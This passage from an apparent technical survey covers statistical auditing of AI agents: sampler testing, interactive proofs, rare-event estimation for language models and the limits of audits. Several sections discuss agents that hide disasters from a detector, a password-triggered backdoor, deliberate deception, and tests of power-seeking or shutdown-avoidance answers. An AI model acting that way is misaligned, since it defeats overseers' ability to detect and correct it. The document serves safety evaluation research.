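Price and colleagues measured a text's probability by replaying it through the code that each program uses to generate text, forcing one token at a time and recording the probabilities. Each program also provides a scoring function for this purpose, but that function runs different code from generation. SGLang's scoring function gave zero probability to 37% of the texts that SGLang had just generated.

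A TV of 0.586 means that an ideal judge with access to all the probabilities could tell which of the two programs wrote a single story 79% of the time, though a reader would probably notice no difference. TV over full texts counts harmless numerical drift as well as changes in behaviour, so an auditor needs a baseline, such as the TV between two deployments that she already considers acceptable. She can also measure TV over categories that matter to her, but she may miss differences within them.

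### Testing samplers by restricting their choices

Computer scientists have worked on a closely related problem since 2019. A sampler is a program that draws random solutions to a set of constraints, such as valid timetables, with probabilities proportional to stated weights. Fast samplers often rely on shortcuts that nobody has proved correct. The first practical tester, Barbarik, handled only uniform targets. Meel, Pote and Chakraborty (2020), in *On Testing of Samplers*, extended the idea to arbitrary weights with a tester called Barbarik2:

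1. Draw one solution from the sampler and one from the target. The second can come from a slow program that is known to be correct.
2. Add constraints that rule out every solution except these two.
3. Run the sampler on the new problem many times and count how often it returns each solution.
4. Compare the counts with the ratio of the two weights, and reject the sampler if they clearly disagree.
5. Repeat with new pairs.

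If the sampler is far from the target, it probably produces its own solution too often and the target's solution too rarely. Restricting it to those two solutions makes the imbalance easy to see. Suppose the target is uniform over 100-bit strings and the sampler draws uniformly from only half of them. Detecting this with ordinary runs would take about 10^15 samples. In the pair test, the target's string has a 50% chance of lying in the missing half, and if it does, the sampler returns its own string every time. A correct sampler would return that string in all 20 of 20 runs only about once in a million tests. An audit of ten pairs with 20 runs each misses the fault less than once in a thousand times.

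The auditor has to know the relative weights of any two outcomes under the target, but not the normalising constant. This suits targets built from a reward, where the ratio of the two weights is exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). If the target also depends on a starting model, this is multiplied by the ratio of that model's probabilities for the two outcomes.

Barbarik2 accepts a sampler, with high probability, if all its probabilities are within a small percentage of the target's. Its guarantee of rejecting a bad sampler assumes that the sampler chooses between the two solutions in the same proportion on the restricted problem as on the original one. Meel and colleagues call this subquery consistency, and say nobody knows how to test it. A sampler could well handle a problem with two solutions correctly and one with billions badly, and it would then pass. The assumption looks even less plausible for a language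 model, because choosing between two given texts is a different task from writing either of them.

The number of queries Barbarik2 needs grows with the square of the largest ratio between two target probabilities. If the purchasing agent should ask 99% of the time, that ratio is 99 for one purchase and about 10^20 for ten. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (Pote and Meel, 2023) avoids this problem with Barbarik3, which sorts outcomes into buckets whose target probabilities differ by at most a factor of two. Barbarik3 first checks that the sampler lands in each bucket about as often as it should, then runs pair tests only within buckets. The number of queries it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of yes-or-no variables in an outcome, where Barbarik2 could need exponentially many. On two real samplers, Barbarik3 used 10 and 450 times fewer samples than Barbarik2. But the auditor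 must be able to compute the target's actual probabilities, not just their ratios.

Later testers replaced the pairs with restrictions that more programs can handle. In *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers*, Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) fix some parts of an outcome and let the sampler fill in the rest. This suits any program that builds its output piece by piece, as language models do. Their tool, CubeProbe, estimates the TV distance itself, so the auditor need not choose an acceptable distance in advance. For n yes-or-no variables and an error of ζ, it needs about n²/ζ⁴ samples. With the multilevel method of Price and colleagues, the number of samples grows as 1/ζ² instead of 1/ζ⁴, which reduces it by a factor of about 400 at an error of 0.05.

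Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning*, test samplers whose outcomes are whole numbers, including targets with no upper limit. To estimate the probability of a number x, their tool, Lachesis, restricts the sampler to a wide interval around x, draws a sample, shrinks the interval until that sample lies on its edge, and repeats until only x is left. The average number of shrinking steps is −log of the probability of x. An outcome with a probability of one in a million therefore takes about 14 steps per pass, whereas ordinary sampling would need around a million runs to see it once. The total amount of work depends on how smoothly the probabilities change from one number to the next. For smooth targets, Lachesis was up to 1,000 times faster than CubeProbe. The method needs outcomes with a natural order, such as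 prices, so it can't be applied directly to plans.

### Testing a language model against an automaton

Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, propose a test that uses only ordinary samples but requires the target to be a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a weight for every move between them. The automaton computes the probability of a text by multiplying the weights along each path that spells it, then adding the products. Mathematicians can prove many properties of such machines, and these properties hold approximately for a language model that is close to one in TV.

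Texts can be arbitrarily long, so the number of outcomes is infinite. The test therefore picks a length θ such that the target gives less than ε/3 of its probability to longer texts. It rejects the model if more than ε/3 of the samples exceed that length. Otherwise it compares the shorter texts with the target, using a standard test for k outcomes, where k is the number of possible texts up to length θ. The number of samples is about

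√k/ε² + (k/log k) × log(1/δ)

where δ is the permitted probability of error. Truncation makes k finite, but k still grows exponentially with θ. With two symbols and texts of up to 20 symbols, k is about 2 million, and a test with ε = δ = 0.05 needs around a million samples. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, texts of just five tokens would require more than 10^24. Agarwal and colleagues have not run the method on real language models, and they name this exponential growth as the reason.

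Their theorem is also too strong. It states that the test accepts every model at a distance below ε and rejects every model above ε, but no finite sample can separate distances just below ε from those just above. The proof sketch relies on a standard test that accepts below ε/3 and rejects above ε, with no guarantee in between, so at best it supports a test with a similar gap.

### Help from someone who knows the distribution

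The company that built an agent may know its outcome distribution far better than any auditor, but it has a stake in the audit's result. An interactive proof lets the auditor use such a party's knowledge without trusting it. The party, called the prover, answers her questions, and she checks the answers against a few samples of her own. In a good protocol, an honest prover can convince her of a true claim, but no prover is likely to convince her of a false one, whatever answers it gives. Chiesa and Gur introduced such proofs for probability distributions in 2018.

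A prover can greatly reduce the number of samples an auditor needs. Without one, the auditor needs nearly k samples to estimate a distribution's entropy, the number of outcomes it uses or its distance from uniform, where k is the number of possible outcomes. Du, Tankala and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties*, credit Herman and Rothblum with protocols that check a prover's claim about any of these properties with about √k samples. For a trillion possible outcomes, that is roughly a million samples, before logarithmic factors. If the target is uniform, the auditor can also use the verified entropy to compute the KL divergence to it.

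Checking that a distribution is uniform takes at least about √k samples, even with a prover's help. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) recounts Chiesa and Gur's argument for this bound. If the distribution is uniform, an honest prover knows nothing more about it than that, so the auditor can work out the prover's answers herself and play both roles. If the distribution is far from uniform, the protocol still protects her, because it works against every prover, including the one she is imitating. Any protocol with fewer than about √k samples would therefore give her a test that uses equally few samples without a prover, and no such test exists. Using several provers who all know the same distribution does not help either.

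The argument also applies to any target the auditor knows completely. A company trying to show that its agent matches such a target can reduce the auditor's computation, but she still needs as many samples as she would without its help.

### Proving a mismatch with a few samples

Canonne and colleagues noticed that the opposite claim is far cheaper to prove. To show that an agent differs from its target, the prover plays a guessing game:

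1. The auditor secretly flips a coin. On heads she draws an outcome from the agent, on tails from the target.
2. She shows the outcome to the prover, who guesses the coin.
3. They repeat this, and she accepts the claim if enough guesses are right.

A prover who knows both distributions does best by guessing "agent" whenever the outcome is more likely under the agent, and is then right with probability (1 + TV)/2. That is 95% of the time if the TV is 0.9, while no prover can be right more than 55% of the time if the TV is 0.1. If the auditor plays 20 rounds and accepts when at least 16 guesses are right, she will wrongly reject a TV of 0.9 about 0.3% of the time and wrongly accept a TV of 0.1 at most 1.9% of the time. These error rates don't depend on the number of possible outcomes.

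The same game can verify several other claims with a constant number of samples. One is that two unknown distributions are far apart. The auditor can use one prover who knows both distributions or two provers who each know one. Another is that two features of an outcome, such as a robot's speed and direction, depend on each other. The auditor pairs the speed from one run with the direction from another, and the prover must tell these shuffled pairs from real ones. Canonne and colleagues also cover the claim that a distribution lies outside a family. The auditor must first learn the family's closest member from samples, and for some families the number of samples needed grows slowly with k.

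A version of the game that requires a wider gap between "close" and "far" also protects the prover's secrets. An auditor who follows the rules learns almost nothing except that the claim is true, because an honest prover's answers nearly always repeat coin flips the auditor already knows.

Wrong guesses prove nothing, because a prover can guess badly on purpose. A company therefore can't use the game to certify its agent, but a rival or whistleblower who has the agent's weights could use it to demonstrate a fault.

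The auditor's samples may also be private, for instance if they are records of real users. Everything she sends to the prover then leaks some information about them. Du and colleagues show that under a strict privacy guarantee, one-round protocols gain nothing from hidden coin flips. For claims about quantities such as entropy, the best known protocol without hidden coins needs about k^(2/3) samples for k possible outcomes, or 100 million samples for a trillion outcomes.

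An auditor who has no prover can train a classifier to make the guesses, as she would to estimate a density ratio. If the classifier correctly identifies the source of 90% of 500 fresh outcomes, then by Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, its true accuracy is above 84.5% and the TV is therefore at least 0.69.

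## Rare events and tails

An agent can match its target distribution closely on average and still cause a disaster far more often than it would under the target. If the disaster is rare enough, an ordinary sample will probably not contain it. The auditor therefore needs to know what a bound on the KL divergence implies about the probability of a single event, and how to estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting occurrences in a sample.

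### What a small KL allows

Let a be the agent's probability of causing the disaster and b the target's. Sorting outcomes into "disaster" and "no disaster" cannot increase the KL, so if the agent-to-target KL is at most K, then

a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log( (1 − a)/(1 − b) ) ≤ K

Suppose b is 10^−9 and K is 0.1 nats. At a = 0.0068, the first term is 0.107 and the second is −0.007, so the sum reaches the limit. The agent can therefore cause the disaster in up to about 0.7% of its runs, nearly seven million times the target rate. No sharper bound is possible, because an agent that causes the disaster at this rate and keeps the target's relative probabilities for all other outcomes has a KL of exactly 0.1 nats.

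A bound on the target-to-agent KL allows even more. The condition is now

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log( (1 − b)/(1 − a) ) ≤ K

Since b is tiny, the left side is almost exactly −log(1 − a), and a can be as large as 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5%.

| Target's probability of the disaster | Agent's highest probability if agent-to-target KL is 0.1 | Agent's highest probability if target-to-agent KL is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
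| 10^−3 | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| 10^−6 | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 10^−9 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| 10^−18 | 0.3% | 9.5% |

Lowering b, the target's probability for the event, from 10^−9 to 10^−18 hardly helps. Under a bound on agent-to-target KL, the agent's permitted rate falls only from 0.7% to 0.3%, and under a bound on target-to-agent KL it doesn't change. With b at 10^−9, keeping the agent's rate below 10^−8 would require an agent-to-target KL below 1.4 × 10^−8 nats, and samples alone cannot certify even a much looser bound.

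A KL estimate is also a poor way to detect rare disasters. If the target probability of a disaster is one in a billion and the agent causes it once in 100,000 runs, the agent causes it 10,000 times too often. This adds less than 0.0001 nats to the KL, so an estimate accurate to two decimal places would not reveal it.

### Bounding the largest ratio

KL averages the log-ratio over all outcomes, so an agent's whole mismatch with the target can be in the disastrous outcomes. A bound on the largest ratio limits how much more likely these outcomes can be under the agent than under the target. If π(y)/p*(y) is at most R for every outcome y, then summing over the disastrous outcomes gives a ≤ R × b, where a and b are the probabilities of disaster under the agent and the target. With R = 10 and b = 10^−9, the agent causes a disaster at most once in 100 million runs on average.

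Samples cannot establish a bound on the largest ratio between the agent's and the target's probabilities, for the same reason that outsiders cannot verify a strict differential privacy guarantee. Even if an auditor computes the exact ratio for every sampled outcome, the largest ratio may belong to an outcome they never sampled. The auditor therefore has to derive the bound from how the agent works.

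Suppose the agent draws 16 plans from the target distribution and carries out the one with the highest score. A disastrous plan can be chosen only if it is among the 16, so R is 16 whatever the scoring rule. A developer can also enforce a bound while a language model writes. The software keeps a running product of the token ratios, and whenever the agent's next token could push the product above R, the software draws that token from the target instead. This keeps the ratio for the whole text from exceeding R.

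Both designs need samples or next-token probabilities from the target, but neither is usually available when the target is built from a reward on finished texts. The designs also limit the agent's rate of causing the disaster only relative to the target's rate, which may be unknown if the target is itself a trained model.

### What counting can show

An auditor concerned about one particular disaster can measure its probability under the agent, a, directly, without estimating the divergence. The chance of seeing no disaster in N independent runs is (1 − a)^N, or about e^(−aN), which falls to 5% when aN = log 20, or about 3. If she sees none, she can therefore state with 95% confidence that a is at most 3/N.

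To show in this way that a is below 10^−9, she needs three billion runs without a disaster. At one run per second, that takes 95 years. Estimating the probability takes even more runs, because the relative error of a count is about 1/√(aN). An error of 10% requires around 100 disasters, which would take about 100 billion runs if a were 10^−9.

Such small probabilities matter because AI systems receive so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will produce one harmful reply a day on average.

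They also showed that a single reply reveals little. They asked five safety-trained models 313 harmful questions, without trying to bypass the models' refusals. For each question, they compared one reply, generated by always choosing the most likely next token, with 10,000 randomly sampled replies. Another model judged whether each reply was harmful.

| Model | Questions with a harmful single reply | Questions with a harmful reply among 10,000 |
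|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would raise at least one false alarm on 63% of the questions. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least for that model's replies.

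### Importance sampling for rare outcomes

Importance sampling, the standard way to estimate Z, can also estimate the probabilities of rare events. To estimate a, the auditor draws outcomes from a proposal distribution g that makes the disaster common and averages the weight π(y)/g(y), counting every harmless outcome as zero.

Suppose the purchasing agent empties its owner's account once in a million runs. The auditor builds a version that does so in half of its runs, with the different ways of emptying the account in the same proportions as in the original. Each run that empties the account then has a weight of 10^−6/0.5, or 2 × 10^−6. If 50 of her 100 runs empty the account, she estimates the original agent's rate as 10^−6, with a typical error of 10%. Counting how often the original agent empties the account would take about 100 million runs to be this precise.

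As with Z, if the reckless version never uses one of the agent's ways of emptying the account, the estimate will be too low, and nothing in the sample will show it.

Importance sampling can estimate extremely small probabilities for some physical systems. Li and colleagues used 100,000 runs to estimate a probability of 5 × 10^−203 for a simulated random system with 4,000 Gaussian inputs. Their methods start from the most likely route to the event and draw samples around it. This requires a smooth boundary between event and non-event, and one route that dominates all others. If the chosen route does not dominate, the estimate can be noisier than one from plain counting. Texts have no such smooth geometry, so auditors of language models need another way to find a good proposal distribution.

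Angell and colleagues make theirs by steering the model. They compute the average difference between its internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Strong steering can produce texts that the original model would almost never write, which makes the weights erratic. So they mix the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and switch back to the original after a set number of tokens. From then on both models give each token the same probability, so the rest of the text does not affect the weight. They use 10% of the questions to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point.

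The estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around 10^−4, whereas plain sampling with the same number would find no harmful reply 95% of the time. However, the comparison used only 10,000 plain samples per question, too few to confirm probabilities much below 10^−4. Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a question, and ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

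### Recombining the model's activations

Importance sampling fails if the auditor can't find any input or proposal that leads to the disaster. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) give the extreme example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

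The experiments tested both approaches on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences, such as English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. The model always chose its highest-scoring next token, and the rare event was choosing one particular token. Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs gave reference values for the probabilities, and the experiments used events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. The methods being tested could use only about 65,000 runs.

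Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs. One made each input token more likely if, on average, it raised the score of the rare output. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, favouring those that gave the rare output a high score, so it could exploit combinations of tokens.

Their third method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), can estimate the probability of a rare output without finding an input that triggers it. The auditor runs the model on n random inputs and records its final activations, the list of 512 numbers from which it computes its scores. She splits each list into two parts, one along a chosen direction and one containing the rest. She then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, and calculates what fraction of them would lead to the rare output. With 65,536 inputs she gets 4.3 billion combinations,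 but a sorting trick lets her calculate the fraction without checking each one.

QLD relies on two assumptions:

1. The two parts are independent. The method makes them uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other, and the estimate is then biased.
2. Both parts contribute about equally to the event. For an event with probability 10^−9, an equal split needs around 32,000 inputs. If the event depends on only one part, recombining does not help and the method needs about a billion, the same as counting. When one part counted twice as much as the other in a simple Gaussian example, the method needed about 100,000.

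Wu and Hilton scored each estimate â of a true probability a with the Itakura–Saito loss, a/â − log(a/â) − 1. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows averages over eight input distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every event | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fitted to the score margin | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
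| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD on average. More samples improved QLD only up to a point and didn't close the gap, so its independence assumption was limiting it. The random walk was the best method for the largest model, where Wu and Hilton think combinations of tokens matter more.

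In one respect, these scores overstate how well the methods would work in an audit. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other events, which an auditor would not have.

### Splitting a rare event into common steps

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested adaptive multilevel splitting on the same models and events. This method expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones, each of which an auditor can measure with a small sample. For example, if an agent must pass through 23 stages to reach a disaster, and has a 40% chance of reaching each stage from the one before, the probability of disaster is 0.4^23, or about 7 × 10^−10.

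Their version works on the final activations. The margin is the rare output's score minus the highest score of any other output, so the event happens when the margin reaches zero.

1. The auditor records activations for about 65,000 random inputs, rescales them, and models each coordinate with a distribution whose extreme values are more common than a Gaussian's.
2. She takes 2,000 of the recorded activations and sets a threshold that 40% of them exceed.
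3. She discards the rest and copies the survivors at random until she has 2,000 again.
4. She moves each copy with 900 small random steps that preserve the modelled distribution, and rejects any step that takes the margin below the threshold.
5. She sets a new, higher threshold and repeats the process until the threshold reaches zero. The product of the surviving fractions is her estimate.

This method does not recombine parts of different activations as QLD does, but its default model also treats the coordinates as independent, and its estimates depend on how that model describes extreme values. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 events for inputs made of random hexadecimal characters. With a Gaussian model, 92% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. The default model, which has heavier tails, reduced this to 8% (one event), and a model with even heavier tails reduced it to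 zero. The choice of model mattered much less on two other input distributions.

The sampler may also find activations that no real input can produce, and the method takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each event.

### Choosing an estimator by the cost of its errors

Importance sampling often found no input that triggered the event, and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu wanted to score such estimates without adjusting them first. For a true probability a and an estimate â, their loss is

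∫ₐ^â (t − a) (t + ε)^(−c) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when â is zero. The exponent c sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. When ε is negligible, c = 1.5 penalises tenfold underestimates and overestimates equally. A larger c penalises underestimates more, and c = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu also rescale the loss so that a tenfold error receives about the same penalty for an event of probability 10^−9 as for one of probability 10^−5.

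| Model | Exponent c | Importance sampling, token by token | Importance sampling, random walk | QLD | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 layers | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 layers | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 layer | 2 | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 layers | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 layers | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

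Importance sampling ranked last here but first in Wu and Hilton's comparison, mainly because the two comparisons handled estimates of zero differently. Wu and Hilton's fitted formula replaced every zero with a reasonable guess based on true probabilities, while the new loss applies the full penalty for missing the event.

Splitting did best when the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally, although its lead over QLD on the two-layer model was negligible. QLD did best when the loss penalized underestimates more. It usually overestimates, especially for the rarest events. The splitting estimates are centred closer to the true values but vary more from event to event, and some are far too low. With c = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too high has a loss of 5.9 and one 1,000 times too low has a loss of 992, so a few severe underestimates can make up most of the average loss.

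An auditor deciding whether to release a system that could cause a catastrophe may therefore prefer QLD, even though it is less accurate. She would prefer splitting if a false alarm were about as bad as a missed danger. She could also multiply the splitting estimates by a safety factor. For the Itakura–Saito loss, the best factor is the average of a/â, but she can't calculate it without knowing the true probabilities.

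The results for the rarest events are uncertain. An event with probability 10^−9 happens about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its reference value has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the events with the least reliable reference values, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model with c = 1.5, but it kept its advantage on the rarer of the remaining events. Every event in this benchmark is a single token chosen by a small model, and nobody has tested these methods for plans or long replies from a large model.

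### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Some queries are much more likely than others to elicit an unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's reply shows that behaviour. They then use the highest probabilities among the test queries to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

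Let p be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. Extreme value theory suggests that, for large n, −log(−log p) increases linearly with log n. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 10^−6 of eliciting a harmful reply, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−3. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries then halves −log p, from 13.8 to 6.9. If this trend continues, each further tenfold increase halves it again, so one query in 10,000 would exceed 3% and one in 100,000 would exceed about 18%. A test with 1,000 queries might well produce no harmful reply, even though the forecast predicts that some queries in a larger set would often elicit one.

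They tested this on Claude models from 2024 and their base models, with machine-written queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits one bell curve to all the test queries after the same transformation.

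| Forecast of the most dangerous query | Fit to the ten highest | Fit to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The forecasts based on the ten highest queries were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the others must have been very far off. A line fitted to only ten points can change noticeably with a different test set.

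Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when each query gets a single answer. This chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful reply. With 100,000 queries and an elicitation probability of 10^−5 for each, it is 63%. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

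Another experiment tested a Claude model on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 generated system prompts (the instructions that set up a model for a particular job). Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer had an average error of 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one, and in those cases the gap was smaller, with an average error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the simpler method.

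The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, an assumption that fails if attackers adapt or people find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would require extrapolating by six.

Even with the same distribution, the forecast can miss a separate group of dangerous queries. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when a message contains a certain password, which happens once in 10 million queries. The ten most dangerous queries in a test of 1,000 will almost certainly not include the password, and extrapolating their trend won't reveal it. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for deliberate deception with a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the agent could meet in use. The auditor would then need an estimator that can detect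 the tiny share of inputs that trigger the deception.

### Estimating from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to calculate such probabilities from a network's weights. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a disaster that happens only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition has a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. Then the disaster has a probability of 10^−18. The auditor can estimate this from about three million runs, one million for each condition, whereas observing the disaster itself would take around 10^18 runs.

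Real networks are far more complicated, and the researchers do not expect people to understand them fully. They want an algorithm that takes the network and an "explanation" of its structure, which may be as long and unreadable as the network. Their central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that there is always an explanation that makes the algorithm at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. They hope that an algorithm that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

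The conjecture isn't fully formal because it requires a "mechanistic" algorithm, which the researchers haven't exactly defined. Roughly, a mechanistic algorithm must deduce its answer from the structure and may not assume that the inputs it has tried are typical. If 100 inputs are tried and all lead to disaster, sampling estimates the probability of disaster at 100%. A mechanistic algorithm with no other evidence of danger would count only those 100 of all possible inputs as disastrous.

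An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. The researchers conjecture that a second algorithm could build the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. They consider doubling the total compute a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

After QLD, the group moved from language models to simpler networks, according to Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*. The group's main result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate the average output of such a network for Gaussian inputs without running it on any inputs. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to every number in the result.

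Cumulant propagation describes the numbers in each layer by their cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The algorithm starts with the input's cumulants and computes each layer's from those of the layer before. Multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants in a simple, exact way. The algorithm approximates the fixed function with a polynomial. Keeping more of the higher cumulants makes the result more accurate but takes longer.

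Wu and colleagues proved two theorems about networks of width n with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions. Like sampling, the basic algorithm takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε². A version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less than sampling, provided ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Both results are averages over random weights, so they do not cover a network designed to fool the algorithm.

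The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256. The best versions of its algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. The algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples, which would usually give an estimate of zero. However, the code often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised it for their hardware.

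No comparable result exists for trained networks. Training can make particular higher cumulants important, and an algorithm that keeps only the lowest ones would miss them. The researchers hope to use the explanation to identify which ones to track, and to update it after every training step. They have made partial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained. In *returning to arc*, the group's executive director calls the wider programme "an ambitious bet".

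### When the detector is wrong

All these methods estimate how often an outcome meets some test, so they need a program that decides whether an outcome is a disaster. The program is trivial to write if the disaster is a single forbidden token. To detect harmful plans, the Alignment Research Center imagines a team of AI models that investigates each output for anything suspicious.

If the agent is more capable than the detector, it may find outputs that are catastrophic but look harmless. Suppose a structural estimate correctly puts the probability of an alarm at 10^−18, but the agent causes an undetected disaster once in a million runs. As an estimate of disaster, that figure is too low by a factor of a trillion, and a better estimator would not help. False alarms make the estimate too high. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 cannot measure a disaster rate of 10^−9,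 so Wu and Hilton recommend defining catastrophe so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident.

Training makes the problem more serious. The Alignment Research Center wants developers to train agents to lower the estimated probability of an alarm, but an agent can do that by avoiding disasters or hiding them from the detector. The researchers consider such hiding one of the two main difficulties with their scheme and believe their work can solve it too, but their published results address only the estimation problem.

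## From the audited sample to the deployed agent

The bounds in the earlier sections describe the distribution that the auditor sampled. Applying them to the deployed agent requires six assumptions: the runs are independent, the test situations resemble the real ones, the agent doesn't change after the audit, it behaves the same way when tested as in deployment, the records are correct, and p* expresses what the designer meant. More runs tighten the bounds but don't make these assumptions more likely to hold.

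### Independent runs

Suppose an auditor runs the purchasing agent 100 times on each of 100 shopping requests and never sees it empty the owner's account. If all 10,000 runs were independent, the 3/N limit would put the rate below 0.03%. But the agent might empty the account every time it gets a certain kind of request. If 2% of requests are of that kind, a sample of 100 has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of including none of them. Applying the limit to the 100 requests instead of the 10,000 runs, she can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 3% of requests are of that kind.

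Runs also depend on each other if they share a memory, or if one run changes a web page that the next one reads. The auditor should reset everything between runs and use a new request each time. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) recommend that an auditor who has to reuse requests calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks and contexts. This gives more accurate error bars, but it cannot add kinds of request missing from the sample.

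### Situations like those in use

If the situations in use differ from the test situations by a total variation distance of 0.01, the probability of any event can be up to one percentage point higher in use, which is more than 30 times the 0.03% bound. If instead no situation is more than, say, ten times as common in use as in the test, the event's probability rises at most tenfold, so the bound becomes 0.3%.

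The usual remedy is to draw test situations from records of real use. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test partly corrects the mismatch but cannot account for changes over time. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, let the new model write that turn, and used another model to simulate tool responses. A monitor flagged 34 serious actions (0.063% of tasks), compared with 73 for the previous model. OpenAI treats this as a signal about internal use, not as a direct measure of safety outside the company, where the tasks are different. Replaying only the last turn also leaves out situations that the new model's own earlier actions would lead to in a long task.

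### Is it still the same agent?

A provider can update an agent, or swap in a cheaper model, without telling anyone. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test. The auditor collects replies from the version she audited and from the version now in service, using the same prompts, and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = (average similarity within the old replies) + (average similarity within the new replies) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

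The similarity of two replies is the number of positions where they have the same token. She shuffles the replies to see how large the MMD can be by chance alone, as in the test that Rauba and colleagues apply to meanings.

Because the formula includes both sets, it detects the collapse onto one answer that their test can miss. If the old agent gave two one-token answers equally often and the new one always gives the first, the MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. But the MMD compares token frequencies one position at a time, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. For example, it is zero between an agent that writes AA and BB equally often and one that writes AB and BA equally often.

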